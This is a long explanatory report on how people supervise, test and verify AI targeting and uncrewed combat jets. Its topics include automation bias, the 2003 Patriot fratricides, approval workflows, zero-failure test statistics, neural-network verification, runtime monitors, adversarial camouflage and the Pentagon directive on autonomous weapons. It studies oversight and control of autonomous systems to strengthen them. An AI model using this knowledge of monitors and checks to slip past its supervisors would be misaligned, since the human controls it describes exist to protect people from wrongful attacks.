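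The manual would also rate a task as riskier if the pilot had little attention to spare. A pilot racing to intercept an enemy fighter may be able to send only one command every five minutes. Search puts the number of drones one person can fly at one for landing with a joystick and potentially hundreds for patrols in fixed areas. By the fan-out formula, 200 jets that each need 30 seconds of attention would have to fly for about 100 minutes between commands, which is conceivable on a quiet patrol but not near an enemy.

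The proposal's weak point is that its probabilities come mostly from simulators. Search acknowledges that operators would have to judge how closely training conditions match live combat, and that a bug in the latest update could cause errors no matter how much training data the software had. Pilots in combat will also lack the specialist who was on call during test flights to interpret odd behaviour.

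An article from the U.S. Naval Institute, written several years before Search's, argues that aircrew trust both human wingmen and machines because they behave predictably and consistently. It therefore recommends that the Navy certify each AI for a particular combination of software, aircraft and mission. Pilots are already restricted in a similar way, since being qualified on the F/A-18 does not entitle a pilot to fly a P-8 patrol aircraft. Search's manual would instead cover many aircraft and missions at once. Under the Naval Institute article's proposal, an AI would still adapt to unfamiliar situations, but aircrew should know in advance which conditions strain the software's decision-making and how it will respond.

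Predictability matters most where aircraft fly close together, but it also helps an enemy, as it does with lost-link procedures. An air force could get most of the benefit by using a runtime monitor to enforce distances and boundaries and leaving the software free to act within them. The pilot would still have to judge unexpected actions within those limits, but fewer of them would be dangerous.

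### Trusting software too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly. The opposite error, disuse, is to ignore or switch off a machine that would have helped. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, a pilot in one DARPA test turned off an AI assistant before it could do anything because he or she was convinced it was dangerous. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, argue that trust should match what the machine can do in the given situation.

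Either error can make approval nearly worthless. In the valley example, the software produced 67 "tank" labels, of which 18 were right and 49 wrong. Suppose the pilot reviews them all and approves 95% of the right ones. The result then depends on how many of the wrong ones the pilot rejects:

| Wrong labels the pilot rejects | Right labels approved | Wrong labels approved | Share of approved labels that are right |
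|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 17.1 | 4.9 | 78% |
| 50% | 17.1 | 24.5 | 41% |
| 10% | 17.1 | 44.1 | 28% |

In the last row, a human has approved every attack, yet the approved labels are hardly more accurate than the software's 27%. A pilot who distrusts the software and rejects all its labels makes no wrongful attacks but also finds no tanks.

Researchers have studied both errors with combat identification aids, which help soldiers tell friend from enemy. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* describes two such aids, which work like the friend-or-foe systems on aircraft but use a microwave or laser signal. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but the difference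 disappeared among participants whom the researchers held accountable for their performance. People can apparently resist some bad advice if they have a reason to check it.

A poor aid may also increase one kind of error without changing another. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* tested 12 soldiers with an aid that was right either every time or 60% of the time. The aid's reliability affected how many friendly targets they engaged, but not how many threats they missed. Counting only missed threats would therefore not have revealed the problem with the less reliable aid.

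Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* quotes Justin Hollands, a Canadian defence researcher, who found that people detected targets much better with automatic help than without it, even when the software was biased. Telling them about the software's bias made them more likely to answer in line with that bias, so a warning does not necessarily make people more sceptical. Their response may still have been sensible if the software was usually right.

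All these experiments used simulated targets, and two of them were small or relied on students. Participants also knew that nobody would die if they were wrong. The experiments are good evidence that an aid's reliability affects people's decisions, but weak evidence of how often a trained pilot would approve a false label in combat.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

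A British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on 22 March when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They sent a friend-or-foe challenge, received no answer and fired. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the crew had followed their rules for self-defence.

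The British inquiry found many contributing causes. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not show. The battery lacked the codes to send a simpler, unencrypted challenge. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had poor information about other aircraft nearby.

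The crew therefore had a label and a missing reply, and both were misleading. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado because its flight path was changing.

Commanders then tried to add a second check by keeping the launchers on standby. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how this failed. Radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its interceptor searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

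An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had warned in 1992 against using Patriot this way, thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The standby rule was supposed to give a human the final decision, but it failed because the person giving the order either did not know what the machine would do next or forgot under pressure.

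The Patriot system's error rate depends on whether its mistakes are compared with the number of engagements or with the number of opportunities for error. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts 11 engagements by US units, nine against enemy missiles and two against friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called the missile defence a substantial success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot units, so the units had millions of opportunities to mistake a friend for an enemy.

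Both assessments are fair. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a very low error rate could account for a large share of the shots. This is the same base-rate problem as with the tanks in the valley. Patriot's crews were also poorly prepared to catch the errors. Hawley found that tests had already revealed classification problems, but the Army had not taught crews about them. It had also cut training after the 1991 Gulf War and put inexperienced people in key positions.

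Giving humans more control had drawbacks too. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to ask, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, there were no more missiles to shoot down. Hawley also accepts that a mass missile attack would overwhelm people who had to approve every shot. The Defense Science Board still recommended more operator control, because missiles and aircraft would probably share the sky in future wars.

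### Faster analysis, slower checking

People and software can do better together than either does alone. In October 2021, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan of the US Army described a trial in which analysts searched satellite images for targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In DOD Experiments, Target Identification Gets Faster, More Accurate With AI* reports that the AI alone was right 44% of the time and people alone about 85%. When the AI showed people where to look, they were right more than 95% of the time, and the work took about 60 minutes instead of more than 320.

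The software is now out of date, so the 44% is only of historical interest. The combined result still shows that a tool worse than its users can improve their work by directing their attention. The analysts no longer had to search 700 square kilometres themselves, and could spend their time judging a few places. O'Callaghan did not say how hard the images were or how many harmless objects the teams marked as targets. The analysts also had an hour at a desk, which suits careful checking much better than a cockpit does.

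Four years later, the Air Force tested AI on planning attacks in a series of trials called DASH. In the second trial, in summer 2025, software and human staff matched aircraft and weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the staff produced three in about 16 minutes. The software was about 400 times faster per plan, but some of its plans would not have worked.

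Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the trials, gave The War Zone the example of a plan that used an infrared weapon in cloudy weather. A reviewer could easily miss the mistake, since the plan would look complete and the weapon might suit the target on a clear day. If checking each plan properly took two minutes, checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff needed to write their three. A reviewer in a hurry would be tempted to check only the plan that looked best.

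The developers had only two weeks to write their tools, and Claude expected a longer effort to remove many of the errors. In the first DASH trial, the Air Force had reported a sevenfold gain in speed with no more mistakes than human staff made. The flaws in the second trial are therefore poor evidence about what today's models can do. They show that checking plans can use up the time saved in writing them, which a comparison of speeds alone would miss.

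### What makes approval a real check

The pilot needs enough time to find a mistake. At 30 seconds each, the valley's 67 labels would take more than half an hour to review, and the pilot's fighter would fly about 500 kilometres in that time. An air force could use software to rank the labels, or it could send some to analysts on the ground, but the analysts would need a working link. Too little activity also causes problems. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Patriot study, described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to stay fully alert for that long.

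Having time to check is of little use to a supervisor who has no evidence beyond the image the software used. Other evidence could be an infrared picture, a report from soldiers nearby or a wider picture of friendly movements. The crew that fired on the Tornado needed the picture of friendly movements, but their battery was not equipped to receive it.

A pilot's power to refuse an attack depends on what happens if the pilot does nothing. If the software needs the pilot's consent, a distracted pilot or a broken link stops the attack, but if the pilot has only a veto, the same distraction lets it go ahead. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulator, people supervising the version with a 30-second veto still failed to notice some problems. Rules that require human judgment over the use of force therefore mean little unless they specify whether an attack goes ahead when the pilot doesn't respond.

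A pilot must also be able to reject a target without first proving the software wrong. That is difficult in a force that teaches its crews to trust the system, as the Army did before 2003. Holding people accountable helped in the experiment with students, but a commander who punishes pilots only for missing targets would give them a reason to approve doubtful ones. Punishing only wrongful attacks could lead pilots to reject correct labels, though that is usually the less harmful error.

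Training has to include cases in which the software is wrong. The Army's inquiry criticised Patriot training for relying on rote drills, and the Defense Science Board recommended exercises with unannounced events. Instructors could slip false labels into practice missions and record how many each pilot rejects. These measurements would replace the invented percentages in the table of approvals. Pilots would probably be more alert in an exercise than on their tenth uneventful patrol, so they would probably reject fewer false labels on patrol than the measurements suggest.

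Training cannot make up for a shortage of time or evidence. After 2003, the Army trained crews to question the system's classifications, but in 2017 Hawley reported that training was still too short and that people moved on before they became truly proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley doubts that even good training would make people reliable supervisors of a system in which they rarely have to intervene.

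### Debriefing an uncrewed jet

After a mission, pilots have time to review decisions that they had no time to check in the air. A human wingman can explain in the debriefing why they turned left or kept a radar on, but an uncrewed jet leaves only recorded data. MIT Lincoln Laboratory is developing an AI assistant called ARCADE that reads the mission plan and the flight data, so that pilots can question it as they would question a human pilot. The laboratory has delivered a prototype to the Air Force unit that experiments with collaborative combat aircraft.

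A tool like this could help with the problem that Search describes. If a jet cut a corner, the pilots could find out whether it was covering more ground or had misread the boundary, and they would know what to expect next time. They could also review labels they had approved and look for errors they had missed. Reviewing labels works only where someone later learned what the object was, because the flight data alone would repeat the sensor's mistake.

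ARCADE's developers say that it has the same problems with invented answers and bias as public language models, and that these models do not use the language of Air Force pilots. Because ARCADE is separate from the software that flew the jet, its explanation of why the jet turned is an interpretation of the records, and it could be convincing but wrong. Pilots who accepted a wrong explanation would carry the wrong lesson into the next mission. Pilots can check ARCADE's answers against the raw data, but the main reason to use the tool is to avoid that work in a debriefing with dozens of questions.

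## What tests and formal proofs can establish

In a debriefing, engineers can find a jet's mistakes only after the flight. To find them earlier, they can test the system on examples or prove mathematically that it meets a requirement. Both methods need a requirement precise enough to separate right results from wrong ones.

### Writing down what "right" means

The braking requirement is the short formula that the runtime monitor uses to calculate the smallest safe gap. Engineers can measure or choose every term in it, and they can use the formula in flight tests, simulations and proofs.

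For recognition, the requirement might be "for every image that shows a T-72, the software answers T-72". But an image is a list of numbers, and no formula identifies the lists that show a T-72 from any angle, in any weather, with or without mud, branches or a missing turret. A program that could identify them all would already be the perfect classifier that the engineers are trying to build.

*The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a full specification is often impractical, and may be impossible, for software that works on images. Researchers who met to discuss the reliability of autonomous systems want new languages for writing specifications. Such a language might describe the objects in a scene and their arrangement, and state how often the software must be right, according to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues,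 2026).

Engineers can already write partial requirements. No tank is 20 metres wide or covers 200 metres in a second, so a label that implies either is wrong. But a label can pass every such check and still be wrong. To assess whether a system labels every image correctly, testers check only a sample of images, and proofs usually cover only the images very close to a chosen one.

### How many trials without an error

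If a system makes an error in a share p of all cases, the chance that it gets through n separate trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers commonly want this chance to be at most 5%, so that a system with an error rate of p or worse would rarely pass by luck. They call this 95% confidence, and it requires

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), or about 3 ÷ p

trials without an error. That makes 299 trials for an error rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, the figures in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which applies the rule to language models.

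A short run of successes therefore proves little by itself. All 14 flight tests of the Guardrails monitor succeeded, but a system that failed 19% of the time would pass 14 independent trials about once in 20 attempts. The Guardrails engineers could also compare the jet's path with what physics predicts. Testers of a classifier have no comparable theory, so they depend much more on the number of successful tests.

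In the valley, 99% of a single sensor's "tank" labels would be correct only if it mislabeled no more than about one in 5,400 harmless vehicles as tanks. To show that rate, testers would have to run the sensor on more than 16,000 harmless vehicles without a single false label, and someone would have to establish what each vehicle was.

Each error raises the number of trials needed. For a limit of 5% at the lower confidence of 90%, *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing learned controllers, requires 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. Testers have to fix the number in advance or correct for checking the results along the way, because a team that keeps adding trials until the result is good enough will pass bad systems too often. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) argues that a count means little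 without the rule for choosing the cases and the definition of an error. If testers discard a dozen "unfair" images after seeing the answers, 299 successes no longer support a claim that the error rate is below 1%.

### What counts as a separate trial

A camera that films one tank for 100 seconds at 30 frames a second produces 3,000 frames, apparently enough to show an error rate of 0.1%. But software that recognises the tank in one frame will probably recognise it in the next, which shows the same tank in the same light from nearly the same angle. A correction from survey statistics estimates how many separate trials a set of related frames is worth:

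separate trials = total frames ÷ (1 + (frames per video − 1) × correlation)

Ten videos of 300 frames each, with a correlation of 0.5 between frames of the same video, are equivalent to 3,000 ÷ 150.5, or about 20, independent trials. Twenty trials without an error are compatible with a true error rate of 14%.

*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of object detection with laser sensors, therefore counts independent units, which may be single frames or whole recordings. It requires a minimum number of these units for each condition and treats that minimum as necessary but not sufficient. The military video on which public detectors did badly had 3,316 frames but came from only 80 recordings, all made at sites in two countries.

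The trials must also represent the conditions of use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) draws test cases at random from a model of those conditions, and notes that existing test cases often do not match the model. An air force's stored images, for example, come from wherever its aircraft happened to fly.

Even a perfect random sample supports only a claim about the average error rate. Suppose the software's only error is that it always misses tanks under one kind of net, and such tanks make up 0.5% of the conditions. It would pass 299 trials about 22% of the time, and the resulting claim of an error rate below 1% would be true. If the enemy then put that net over every tank, the software would miss them all. Testers could rule this out by running 299 trials in every condition, but covering the 8,640 combinations of angle, ground, turret position and fuel tanks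 counted earlier would take about 2.6 million trials per vehicle type.

### After a software update

Test results apply only to the software version tested. Retraining a network to recognise one new vehicle can change any of its parameters, and therefore its output for any earlier image. If the Air Force repeated 2,995 trials for each of the 72 combinations of aircraft and mission software that monthly updates could produce in a year, it would need about 216,000 trials. Farrell and colleagues recommend designs that let engineers recheck only the parts a change affects, an approach that works better at the boundary between flight and mission software than inside a neural network.

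Rerunning the old test images takes little effort, but developers who see the results after every update will gradually fit the software to those images, and the score will rise faster than real performance.

Comparing the new version with the old one is more promising, because nobody needs to know what the images show. Suppose testers have shown that the old version's error rate is at most 0.1%. If both versions then give the same answers on 2,995 new random images from the same conditions, testers can conclude with at least 90% confidence that the versions disagree at most 0.1% of the time and that the new version's error rate is at most 0.2%. This works for a small update, but an update meant to correct errors has to change some answers, and someone must then check whether each change is an improvement.

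For small networks, engineers can instead try to prove that two networks agree. CAISAR, the platform that Alberti and colleagues built, lets a user state that the outputs of two networks with five inputs differ by at most 0.125 anywhere in their input range. It then translates the statement for existing proof tools.

### Simulation, scenario search and live flights

Live flights are too expensive to repeat thousands of times, so most trials have to be simulated. Testers can simulate random missions to estimate how often a failure happens. To find failures in far fewer runs, they can use scenario search, in which a program varies the wind, the enemy's path and the moment the link drops, then concentrates on the cases that brought the jet closest to disaster. Ten crashes in 1,000 of these runs would not mean a crash rate of 1%, because the search favors dangerous conditions. According to Valentin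 and colleagues, methods that look for failures without examining a system's inner workings formed an important part of the safety evidence for ACAS X, an airborne collision avoidance system.

Engineers can turn search results into a rate if they know how common each dangerous scenario is. For example, if an engine fails in a hard turn once in 10,000 flights, and the jet crashes in 20 of 1,000 simulated cases, this scenario causes

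20/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 2 crashes per million flights

Random simulation would take about 500,000 flights to produce one such crash. Nobody knows the corresponding frequency for a decoy the enemy has not built yet.

Live flights reveal effects that a simulator leaves out. Farrell and colleagues describe how engineers checked a robotic arm for catching space debris against 20 requirements, both in simulation and on a physical test rig. Some requirements that looked satisfactory in simulation conflicted with the limits of the real hardware.

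Engineers validate a flight simulator by flying a manoeuvre, giving the simulator the same commands and comparing the two paths. They should set the acceptable difference beforehand and test the simulator on flights they did not use to tune it. A good match is evidence of the simulator's accuracy only near the speeds, weights and altitudes they flew. If the paths differ, engineers can add the missing behaviour to the model, as they could with the small g-force overshoot in the Guardrails flights.

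A simulator that produces images for recognition is harder to validate. Its images may look realistic to a person but lack a detail that the network relies on. Engineers can check it better by recreating real scenes in the simulator and seeing whether the software makes the same mistakes on both versions. If the software recognizes 90 of 100 tanks in each version but misses different ones, the matching scores give little reason to trust the simulator's prediction for a new scene. Engineers may have no real images of an enemy's newest vehicle to use for this comparison. A simulated opponent also fights only in ways its programmers thought of.

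### Proving something about a neural network

A test checks one input at a time, while a formal proof can cover infinitely many. In the most common kind of proof, engineers choose an image, allow every pixel to change by a small amount, and show that no combination of these changes alters the label, a property called local robustness.

The proof tool works with ranges instead of single numbers. Take a toy network with two inputs, x between 0.5 and 0.7 and y between 0.2 and 0.4. Its middle layer calculates

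A = max(0, 2x − y), which lies between 0.6 and 1.2

B = max(0, x + y − 0.8), which lies between 0 and 0.3

and its tank score exceeds its truck score by A − 2.5B. With the lowest A and the highest B, this lead is 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15, so the tool cannot yet rule out "truck". However, that combination is impossible, because A is lowest when x is 0.5 and B is highest when x is 0.7. The tool therefore splits the range of x and calculates each half separately:

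| Range of x | Lowest A | Highest B | Smallest lead for "tank" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

The lead is positive in both halves, which completes the proof. Engineers call the first step "bound propagation" and the splitting "branch and bound". Twenty rounds of splitting can produce a million cases, so the search often runs out of time on hard problems.

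The best tools in the field's annual competition combine these two steps (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding an input that broke it in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers had created it in two months with an AI coding tool.

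The networks had between about 100 and 138 million parameters. The difficulty depended heavily on the number of inputs and on what the tools had to prove, as the winner's results on four sets of problems show:

| Task | Inputs | Parameters | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advice to avoid a collision | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety limits for simple control tasks | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
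| Distance to a vehicle in a generated image | 5 | 0.5–68 million | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Labels of small photographs in 100 classes | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |

Proofs are much more useful in the first two rows, because a few numbers, such as distance and speed, can describe the whole situation. The control proofs cover every state within the chosen limits, rather than only those near a tested example. Some of the collision problems originally took days or never finished, but three tools now settle all 186 within about two minutes each.

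Formal proof tools are even further from being able to verify modern recognition networks. The competition included a version of the YOLO detector, but its designers had replaced most of the network with a much smaller one and used images 52 pixels square. The public detectors tested on military video used images with about 150 times as many pixels. The tools also had to prove only that at least one predicted box would still find the object.

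Training a network so that a tool can prove its robustness usually makes it less accurate. On a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, one network trained this way was right 83.5% of the time. For 66.0% of the images, the winning tool could prove that the network's answer was right and would stay right if every pixel changed by up to 0.8% of the brightness range. For changes of up to 3.1%, a network of the same design was right 57.2% of the time, with proofs for 35.5% of the images.

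Proof tools can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues report 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such answer from the winner. A correct proof may also concern a slightly different program from the one on the aircraft. Alberti and colleagues point out that most specifications assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results. Software also often rescales an image before the network receives it, and the specification may omit that step.

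### Why the proof does not cover new camouflage

A net over a tank may change hundreds of pixels by half the brightness range, so a proof that covers changes of up to 0.8% of that range does not apply to the resulting images.

Engineers cannot solve this by raising the limit to half the brightness range. If any image of a tank is averaged pixel by pixel with any image of a truck, the result differs from each original by at most half the range. The software would have to label it both "tank" and "truck", which no classifier can do. The limit has to stay small because it allows every possible change within it, including changes that turn a picture of one object into a picture of another.

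Moving the camera is a more natural kind of change, and one set of competition problems covers it. But the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a jet flying at 250 metres per second travels in 40 billionths of a second.

The proof that uses generated images, listed in the table, comes closer to what a pilot needs. One network generates an image of a vehicle from five numbers: the distance to the vehicle and four that control the surroundings. The proof tool checks that a second network estimates the distance correctly across a range of those numbers. Because the proof varies the scene instead of individual pixels, it can cover changes that alter much of the image. It still covers only images that the first network can generate, which may not include a new camouflage scheme absent from its training data.

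### When the camera is allowed to be wrong

An aircraft that steers by camera can often tolerate some errors, so engineers may need to prove only that it will probably reach its goal. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, do this in three steps:

1. They divide the possible positions and speeds into small tiles, place the system in each tile many times and count the errors in its estimates. The counts give a range for the probability of each error, such as 5% to 12%.
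2. They combine these ranges with the known controller and equations of motion to work out where the system could go next from each tile. A program then picks the least favourable probabilities within the ranges and calculates the lowest chance of success.
3. They collect new data in the place where the system will be used, and calculate how likely it is that the error probabilities there fall within the same ranges.

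In the first experiment, a simulated vehicle had to reach a waypoint without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. With 576 tiles and 200 estimates per tile, the method guaranteed success in at least 69% of runs from the starting point. This guarantee was very cautious, since the vehicle succeeded in all 4,000 runs under unchanged conditions. It also depended on tile size. In a separate comparison with the same vehicle, halving the tiles' width raised the guaranteed success rate from under 4% to over 99.9%.

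The third step gave a 65% to 78% chance that the model fitted the unchanged conditions, and a 0% chance for each of ten altered ones. The separation is clear, but the alterations were severe. The mildest cut the vehicle's success rate to 50.5% and the worst to 2.5%. Peper and colleagues excluded milder alterations, which an operator is most likely to overlook, because they could not establish whether the model covered them.

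In the second experiment, a car had to build up speed to climb a hill, with its position estimated from a noisy picture. The method guaranteed success at least 99.9% of the time from two starting points, but at both points the car was already near the top and moving fast.

The guarantee assumes that the engineers know the controller and the equations of motion, and that the recorded runs are independent. The model also draws a new random disturbance at every step, whereas fog or a dirty lens would cause similar errors for many steps in a row. The overall measure of the model's fit is a median across the tiles, so the fit could be much worse in almost half of them.

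The number of tiles required is the main obstacle to using the method on a fighter. Both experiments needed only two numbers to describe the system's state. Describing a jet's position, speed and orientation takes at least nine, and dividing the range of each into 20 steps would produce 512 billion tiles.

### Checking an estimate during the flight

A system can also catch camera errors as they happen. Valentin and colleagues do this with a geometric check on the four corners of a runway. The corners supply eight measurements, while the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns. Because there are two extra measurements, the system can calculate the best-fitting position and orientation, then check how far the measured corners are from where that fit would place them. The idea comes from satellite navigation, where receivers use extra satellites to detect a faulty signal.

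The software divides each mismatch by the standard deviation (the typical size of the error) that the network gives for that measurement, then squares the results and adds them up. If the stated uncertainties are right, the total exceeds a limit L with probability e^(−L/2). A limit of 13.8 gives one false alarm per 1,000 images, which could mean one every half-minute at 30 images a second. A working system would need a higher limit or would have to wait for several alarms in a row.

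The check depends on accurate uncertainties. On the team's validation images, the network's standard deviations were too small and needed to be about 20% larger. With the same limit of 13.8, an error of that size would raise the false alarm rate from one to about eight per 1,000. Uncertainties that are too large reduce false alarms but let more bad estimates through.

The team trained the system on about 10,000 images and ran it at 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop. Its average error was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels, depending on the network. These results are good, but the conditions were favourable because the team had cropped every image around the runway beforehand and tested the check on only one kind of artificial error.

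Valentin and colleagues supplemented the network's stated uncertainty with independent information about the runway's known shape, because a network can be both confident and badly wrong outside its training conditions. An enemy vehicle has no published position or orientation to compare with the image, so the same method has much less independent information to use.

### When the opponent adapts

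The zero-failure rule and the probabilistic guarantee both assume that future cases will come from the same mix as the tested ones. An opponent can change that mix on purpose. If one does, even a large number of successful trials shows only how the software performed before the opponent reacted.

Evidence is most likely to remain valid against an adapting opponent where physics limits what the opponent can do. If no enemy aircraft can exceed a certain speed or turn harder than 9 g, a proof can cover every path within those limits, whatever the pilot intends. Nobody can list similar limits on what a crew might paint on a vehicle, hang over it or build next to it.

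The landing check cannot detect errors that all four corners share, so an opponent could also defeat it by laying out a false runway of the right shape. The aircraft would need another source, such as satellite navigation, to detect the false runway.

Testers can imitate an adapting opponent by giving a separate team the software, some vehicles and a budget for nets, paint and decoys. If the team fools the software, it has proved that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that there is none, because a real enemy may have more time or a better idea. The testers should report the software's accuracy against the most effective disguise the team found, since an average would include disguises that no informed enemy would choose.

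### Testing the whole team

A pilot, an uncrewed jet and its software can each pass their own tests and still fail together. Suppose an attack order expires 30 seconds after the jet proposes a target, the link takes up to 5 seconds, and the pilot needs 20 seconds to judge a target. One proposal then takes up to 25 seconds, which is within the limit. But if two jets propose targets at once, the pilot spends 20 seconds on the first before starting the second, and the second approval can arrive 15 seconds too late. A pilot who notices this will start judging faster than in the tests that produced the 20-second figure.

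Engineers can connect the parts by writing a contract for each. The recognition software's contract might guarantee 90% accuracy when the sensor looks down at an angle between 15 and 30 degrees, and the mission software's contract might guarantee that the jet keeps the sensor within that range. Engineers can then check each part with whatever method suits it. But if a runtime monitor pulls the jet up to avoid a collision and the angle leaves that range, the accuracy guarantee no longer holds, even though every program has worked as designed.

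Combining test results for separate parts gives a weaker guarantee for the whole system. If testers show with 95% confidence that each of three parts fails in at most 1% of missions, they can conclude only with at least 85% confidence that at least one part fails in at most 3% of missions. Even this holds only if they tested each part under the conditions that the other parts create. According to Farrell and colleagues, it is still an open question how to combine proofs, simulations and experiments into one measure of confidence.

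A more practical approach comes from a project in which a robot handed table legs to a person. The robot had to check the person's gaze, hand position and grip before letting go. Researchers applied formal proofs, simulations and physical experiments to the same task, and used the results of each to correct the models and requirements of the others. This can reveal a wrong assumption that any single method would miss, but the task was far narrower than a combat mission.

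The French Army runs a challenge closer to teaming, in which operators in a vehicle direct robots across a series of lines without being detected. Farrell and colleagues list questions that it leaves open, including how to guarantee that a robot will stop and warn its operator when it cannot go on, how it should retrace its path after losing contact, and how a ground robot and a drone can disable a trap together.

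A team test for uncrewed jets would count whole missions and vary the pilots, the software versions and the quality of the link. Missions flown by the same pilot are not independent, just like frames from the same video. If ten pilots fly 30 missions each, the 300 missions still sample only ten people, and a habit that all ten learned from the same instructor would appear in every result. Simulators could supply most of the missions, with live flights to check the simulated results.

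To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of missions lead to a wrongful attack, testers would need to run 299 independent missions with no wrongful attacks. At two live missions a day, that would take about five months. If the software were updated monthly, it would change at least four times before the trial ended.

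## The rules and evidence required before use

If testers finished 299 missions without a wrongful attack, someone would still have to decide whether that was enough to put the jet into service. Three authorities share this decision for an armed uncrewed aircraft, deciding whether it is safe to fly, whether the country's forces may use the weapon system at all, and whether to use it on a particular mission.

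| Approval | Who grants it in the US Air Force | Main evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe to fly (airworthiness) | The service's airworthiness authority, an engineering office | Structural tests, flight tests, analysis of the flight software | Whether the jet can tell a tank from a tractor |
| Lawful to use | Service lawyers, plus senior Pentagon officials for some autonomous weapons | Intended use, test results, expected effects | Whether an attack in this valley would be lawful |
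| Permitted on this mission | A commander, within the rules of engagement | Intelligence, target identification, an estimate of civilian harm | Whether the facts still hold when the weapon arrives |

One approval does not imply another. A jet can be airworthy even if its software mislabels tractors as tanks, and a weapon that has passed its legal review can still be forbidden in an area full of refugees. A commander's permission may last an hour, while an airworthiness approval can last for years if nobody changes the airframe or the flight software.

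### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, was first issued in November 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". If the operator can watch and stop such a weapon, it is "operator-supervised" but still counts as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may find, identify and track those targets, and may time the shot. These definitions are American, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that countries have not agreed on an international one.

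Both kinds of weapon must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". In a paper for the UN talks in 2018, the US government called it a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons and situations, and added that human judgment does not require manual control. Britain's equivalent phrase is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. Neither phrase makes clear whether a pilot with 20 seconds and one radar image is exercising judgment.

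A fair argument for this vagueness is that a ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles and a jet that searches for tanks need very different kinds of supervision, and a fixed rule would probably be wrong for one of them. But the vagueness also means that outsiders can hardly ever show that a weapon fails the test. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive was a serious attempt at oversight but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

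The directive requires developers to verify and validate the hardware and software, then test the whole system under realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for new instructions. After a change to the system, engineers must rerun tests to show that the critical safety features still work. But the directive doesn't set a maximum error rate or a number of trials, so testing against five camouflage nets could satisfy it as well as testing against five hundred.

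Some weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the research chief before development and the acquisition chief before fielding. The main exemptions are:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode designed to work autonomously;
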